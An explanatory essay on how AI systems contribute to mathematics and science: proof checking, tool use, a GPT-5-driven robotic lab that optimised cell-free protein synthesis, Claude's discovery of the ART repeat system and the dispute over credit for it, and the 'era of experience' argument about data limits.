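| OpenAI's manuscripts | About 4,000 problems posed by OpenAI | Lean for some, human readers for others | The model's corpus |

The choice of problem is an important contribution in every case. The axioms imply infinitely many theorems, most of which nobody would care about, and no checker can identify the interesting ones. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste as an open research question. They also note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research often requires inventing new ones.

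It is harder to judge how much people contributed to OpenAI's manuscripts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly all of the manuscripts came from one AI agent responding to one prompt. But OpenAI had not published the prompts, so outsiders could not see whether they contained useful hints.

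### Solutions that were already in the literature

The influence of earlier papers is the hardest to measure. Lean can check that a proof is correct but not that it is new. A problem's appearance on a list of open problems shows only that the list's maintainers don't know of a solution. A model trained on a forgotten paper could reproduce its solution, and people might mistake this for a discovery until somebody found the paper.

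Many cases fall between copying a proof and inventing a method. Adamczewski and Bloom note that human mathematicians also solve open problems by combining known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known methods. Most of the problems in his test, however, have received much attention from mathematicians in recent decades. He therefore thinks a solution would probably contain important new ideas, though he allows that some of the problems may have surprisingly simple solutions.

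The same uncertainty applies to the problems on which AlphaEvolve matched the best known result. It started each time from a simple or random construction, but Gemini's training data may have included papers describing the best known one. A match is therefore weaker evidence of discovery than an improvement on the record, since nobody had published the improved result.

The First Proof project tries to rule out copying by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published. In its second round, four AI systems submitted 39 solutions to ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one passing solution. Thirty specialists judged the proofs for correctness, novelty and citations. The systems could draw on any published technique, but they couldn't have learned the finished proofs from their training data.

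## Tools and laboratory experiments: facts that must be observed

A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from the axioms, but no program can work out by reasoning alone whether an untested compound will kill a bacterium. Even if the laws of physics determine the answer, nobody can simulate every atom in a bacterium, and anyone who tried would first have to measure what the bacterium contained. A chemist can use existing knowledge to rule out some compounds and rank the others, but then has to test them. A language model can help with the ranking, but it still needs the test results.

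### How a model gets outside information

Developers give models access to tools, which are programs or machines outside the model. The model writes a request, such as a search query, in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model can read during one task. The model can then use the result and make further requests.

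A web search can return things that people have observed since the model's training ended. A scientific database may hold measurements that nobody has examined closely, and an instrument can supply new ones. A simulator only calculates what an instrument would probably measure. Some tools, like the Python interpreter in Absolute Zero, supply derived information.

A model's users also supply observations. A programmer might paste in an error message from a private server and later report that the suggested fix worked. A biologist might upload unpublished results. Such reports can be wrong, and many users never report what happened, so their silence doesn't show that an answer was right. Developers also need permission to train on these conversations.

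### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

Suppose a survey team measures the unsounded lake and publishes a depth of 212 meters. A model with a search tool can find the page and give the right depth. Searching doesn't change its weights, so if another user asks the next day with search switched off, the model can only guess.

A fact in the context is easy to check against its source and to replace when somebody measures the lake again. But the model has to find and read the page each time, and it may overlook one sentence in a very long context. A fact in the weights is available in every task without a search, but it is hard to correct and has no source attached.

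Developers can move facts from the context to the weights by training on transcripts of finished tasks. In this example, the transcript contains the question, the search query, the survey team's page and the model's answer. If developers train a new model on all of it as ordinary text, the model learns to predict "212" along with the rest. With enough such transcripts in varied wording, it may learn to give the depth without searching. It would learn any misprint on the page in the same way.

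In reinforcement learning, by contrast, developers commonly leave the tool's output out of the update because the model didn't write it. The training then mainly teaches the model when and how to search. A depth that the search returns gets into the weights only through the model's own words, for example when it repeats the number in its answer.

### A robotic lab that makes proteins

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the lysate, a liquid that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and an energy source. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

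Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). GPT-5 had to find a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein, whose quantity the lab could measure by its glow.

GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times each and had room for controls. A program checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots then combined the ingredients, usually left the mixtures for 20 hours and measured their glow. Software returned the results to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

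| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What GPT-5 had to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Its weights alone |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients it had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | The internet, a computer, more detailed data, a rival team's paper, and better DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same as in round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The same, with its reasoning graded by criteria that experts wrote |

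These mixtures add up to 28,008, but the paper gives 29,527 as the total for the six rounds. The whole project used over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes all 36,000 to the six rounds.

### Where the savings came from

The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, set by Olsen and colleagues in 2025. The cost per gram is the price of a liter of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 per liter and yielded 2.4 grams. The new mixture yielded 3.04 grams per liter, which implies a price of about $1,283 per liter, so the saving came from both a cheaper mixture and a higher yield.

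By the paper's figures, over 80 per cent of the saving per liter came from using less lysate and DNA. But the six best recipes all used the same amounts of these two ingredients, and those amounts match the lab's standard protocol, so people probably chose them. GPT-5's main contribution was finding mixtures that gave a high yield with those amounts.

The comparison with Olsen's recipe is also uneven. The $698 figure is based on the yield Olsen's team reported from its own lab. Ginkgo improved its lysate during the project, but Smith and colleagues assumed the same lysate price as Olsen's team. Part of the higher yield may therefore have come from better lysate. Testing both recipes with the same lysate would separate the effect of the recipe from that of the lysate.

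Some useful knowledge did come from GPT-5's weights. Before it received Olsen's paper, it identified nucleoside triphosphates, the energy-rich building blocks of RNA, as a large part of the cost. It suggested cheaper ingredients from which the lysate could make them, including three that had been critical to Olsen's savings. OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after Olsen's preprint appeared, so the model was probably not trained on the preprint, though older papers may have contained the idea. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients in all, and several were in the best recipes.

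Results improved sharply in round 3, when GPT-5 could read Olsen's paper and analyze data on a computer. The DNA and lysate improved at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought the ones GPT-5 requested. They also did the tests behind the $422 figure by hand, in small tubes instead of plates. OpenAI acknowledges that the work needed human oversight and covered only one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected six of them and another test detected nine.

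Another language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, graded the designs for rounds 0 to 2 before the robots ran them. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low grades, and the results kept improving in rounds 3 and 4, when the team used no grades. A model could judge whether a design sounded reasonable, but this judgment predicted the yield poorly.

GPT-5 received the results as files in its context. Smith and colleagues say they had enough data for reinforcement learning but don't describe any such training. Another copy of GPT-5 would have no information about the experiments unless someone gave it the files.

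### Choosing an experiment that will be informative

Even a robotic lab can test only a small fraction of the possible mixtures. One way to choose among experiments is by expected information gain, the amount by which a result should reduce the uncertainty about something one wants to know. If C is the unknown cause of a problem and Y is the result of the experiment, the expected information gain is

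H(C) − E[H(C|Y)],

where E is the average over possible results. This is the mutual information between the cause and the result.

Suppose the yield is low either because the mixture turns acidic or because it runs out of nucleotides, and the two causes seem equally likely. The uncertainty is then one bit. Adding buffer, which keeps the acidity steady, has a 90 per cent chance of raising the yield if acidity is the cause and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Adding both buffer and nucleotides has a 90 per cent chance of raising the yield in either case.

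| Experiment | Chance of a higher yield | Uncertainty afterwards | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add buffer | 50% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Add buffer and nucleotides | 90% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The second experiment is more likely to produce a good mixture today, but it can't identify the cause, so the lab might go on paying for nucleotides it doesn't need.

Experiments can also be more informative when they test several things at once. Suppose exactly one of eight compounds blocks an enzyme, and the compounds don't affect one another. Testing one compound gives 0.54 bits of information on average, because it probably won't block the enzyme. Testing a mixture of four gives one bit, because the two possible results are equally likely. The lab can then keep halving the group that contains the right compound and find it in three tests total. Testing one compound at a time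 takes 4.4 tests on average.

Calculating expected information gain requires a list of possible causes and a probability for each. If the list omits the real cause, such as a lack of oxygen in the wells, even the experiment with the highest expected gain may mislead. Smith and colleagues don't say that GPT-5 made this calculation. Its output was a written discussion of the results and proposals for what to try next.

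Making measurements more precise can help as much as making more of them. In round 0, copies of the same mixture varied by over 40 per cent on some plates, which GPT-5 criticized in its notes. The staff then changed several solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. With random errors of 40 per cent, the lab would have needed more than five times as many copies to reach the same precision.

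Some of GPT-5's conclusions still need a proper test. In round 5, mixtures with spermidine typically yielded 0.253 grams per liter, and those without it 0.131. But GPT-5 had chosen which mixtures contained spermidine, and their other ingredients may also have been better. Testing pairs of mixtures that differed only in spermidine would have given clearer evidence.

### Simulators and their errors

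A simulator uses earlier observations to make predictions at little expense. Engineers can measure how air flows around a few wings, find equations that fit the measurements, and calculate the flow around thousands of wings that nobody has built. These predictions are derived from the observed measurements, and they can give a model far more training data than a wind tunnel could.

A model that trains on the predictions also learns the simulator's errors, and searching for the best result makes those errors more harmful. Suppose a simulator compares 10,000 recipes that would all yield 1 gram per liter, and its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 grams per liter. The top-ranked recipe will appear to yield about 1.39 grams per liter, although it is no better than the others. A model trained on the recipes with the highest predictions would learn whatever the simulator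 overrates. Testing a few of the top recipes in a lab would reveal the problem and provide measurements that could help correct the simulator.

Even a real experiment can be an imperfect substitute for another. The experiments used plates because robots could fill them quickly, but the tiny wells let in less oxygen than the tubes. Of the six best recipes, the one with the lowest cost in tubes yielded 3.04 grams per liter there but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, the lowest plate yield of the six. The recipe with the lowest tube yield, 2.75 grams per liter, yielded 0.53 in the plates. The differences between tubes were small compared with the measurement errors, but a team that selected recipes only by plate yield could have missed its cheapest one. After round 3, Smith and colleagues reduced this risk by retesting a varied selection of good mixtures in other containers.

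### An enzyme system in public DNA data

Some observations have been in public databases for years without anyone noticing what they imply. Biologists sequence DNA from whole communities of microbes, and the collections double about every four years. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found something new in these data.

The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. RNA carries genetic instructions, and cells normally make it from DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search through 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours. They identified about 3,500 candidate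 systems and chose 20 for detailed reports.

One copy of Claude noticed a series of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. Each unit was about 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA) long. The repeats were next to the gene for a known reverse transcriptase and a gene for a protein of unknown function. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists have adapted for gene editing. Claude counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

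The repeats were derived information, since anyone could have found them by reading the sequences closely enough. Finding out whether a virus uses them takes experiments. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic first looked at data from a 2022 experiment in which other scientists had measured RNA during a viral infection. The data showed that the repeats produced many short RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found similar molecules. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme works, that it uses these RNAs or that the system can edit genes.

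Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to the company's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, people wrote the initial instructions and did the lab work, while the agents decided which leads to follow.

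### The Copenhagen group's claim

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that he said Anthropic's finding matched it. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre said he first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago, using the same infection data. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes to Claude.

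Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre does not claim to have proof that his work was taken. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says Claude may have trained on information from his work, but he finds it more plausible that people guided the search to a greater degree than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

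| Source | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Public data and earlier papers | The DNA sequences, the known enzyme and the RNA measurements from 2022 |
| Anthropic's scientists | The choice of reverse transcriptases, the instructions, further analysis and the experiments |
| Claude | The selection of candidates, the recognition of the repeats and a report on them |
| The new experiment | Evidence that *E. coli* makes short RNAs from the repeats |
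| Mestre's group | Earlier unpublished work on the same system, by Mestre's account; its influence on the search is unproven |

Claude may have found the repeats independently, because the public data were sufficient and Mestre's group had used some of the same data. Yoon and colleagues say that transcripts show Claude recognizing the repeats directly in the DNA. They also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These findings are evidence of how Claude noticed the pattern, but they can't rule out that earlier training made it more likely to look there. A stronger test would give the same instructions and data to a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model also found the repeats, his work would not have been necessary for the discovery.

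The instructions contained expert judgment, since someone had to know that unusual reverse transcriptases were worth looking for. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist quoted by Scripps News, points out that four of the six scientists who wrote the paper are senior molecular biologists. He also expects the dispute to make researchers more cautious about giving unpublished results to AI models. The Insider reports that Mestre is already moving his projects to other companies' models. Developers could lose valuable observations this way, even if they never train on them, because a model can't help interpret results it doesn't receive.

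### The "era of experience"

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton, who wrote the "bitter lesson", believe that AI systems should learn mainly from their own contact with the world. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* divides recent AI research into three periods, ending with the era of experience. In the first, the "era of simulation", programs such as AlphaZero learned from games with exact rules. In the second, the "era of human data", language models could do far more kinds of things, but they lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves because they learned by imitating people. Silver and Sutton expect the most useful human data in mathematics, programming and science to run out soon. They add that those data don't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs.

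In the "era of experience", an agent (a system that takes actions to reach a goal) would learn from a stream of events over months or years, instead of from short, separate conversations. It would use instruments and computers directly and plan by predicting the effects of its actions. Its reasoning might no longer resemble human thought. Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained to imitate people 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond such ideas by testing predictions, so a system that only imitates human reasoning could remain stuck with the mistakes of its time.

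Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an action. A model can learn that a strange cake recipe is better than an expert thinks if people bake the cake and report how it tastes, but not if the expert only reads the recipe and scores it. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. The protein project used both kinds of judgment, since the language model that acted as a laboratory head scored designs by reading them and the robots measured what the mixtures produced.

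### Why experience may be slow to collect

Experiments are much slower than games. The protein project produced almost 150,000 measurements in six months, or about 800 a day. In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played about 1.6 million games a day. More robots could run more reactions at once, but when each reaction takes 20 hours, a lab can't design an experiment from today's results and see its outcome the same day. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug will still need trials that nobody can complete overnight, and say that this may naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

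Rewards can also be rare. A drug trial may last for years and end in a single yes-or-no result, which by itself would provide at most one bit of information. Silver and Sutton's agent would also learn to predict its other observations, so it could learn from a trial's blood tests and scans long before the final result. It would still have to work out which of those measurements matter for patients.

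People also have to build the environments where a system gains experience. GPT-5 could choose ingredients and amounts, but Ginkgo's staff had decided which machines to use and written the instructions for running them. Hindustan Times reports that human scientists carry out all of Anthropic's biology experiments. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer quoted by Scripps News, says robots are still far from doing the delicate, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. A lab can automate thousands of similar reactions more easily than an experiment nobody has done before.

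One argument based on these difficulties is that data will slow AI progress even if computers keep getting faster. Once a system has learned most of what it can from existing data, it has to wait for new observations. If a research project takes three months of planning and analysis and nine months of experiments, even a model that did the planning and analysis instantly would only shorten the project from 12 months to nine.

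The argument is weaker if better reasoning reduces the number of experiments needed. If the model chose experiments well enough to need only half as many, the same project could take four and a half months. Existing data may also contain a great deal that nobody has worked out, as the ART repeats suggest. Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and supplies, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of running an autonomous lab, so a cheaper way to make proteins would let a lab run more experiments that use them with the same budget.

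The need for new data will therefore slow progress more in some subjects than in others. Mathematics and much of programming need few new observations, so faster computers can keep helping. In medicine, a model may be able to choose better drugs to test, but researchers may still have to follow patients for ten years to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that time.
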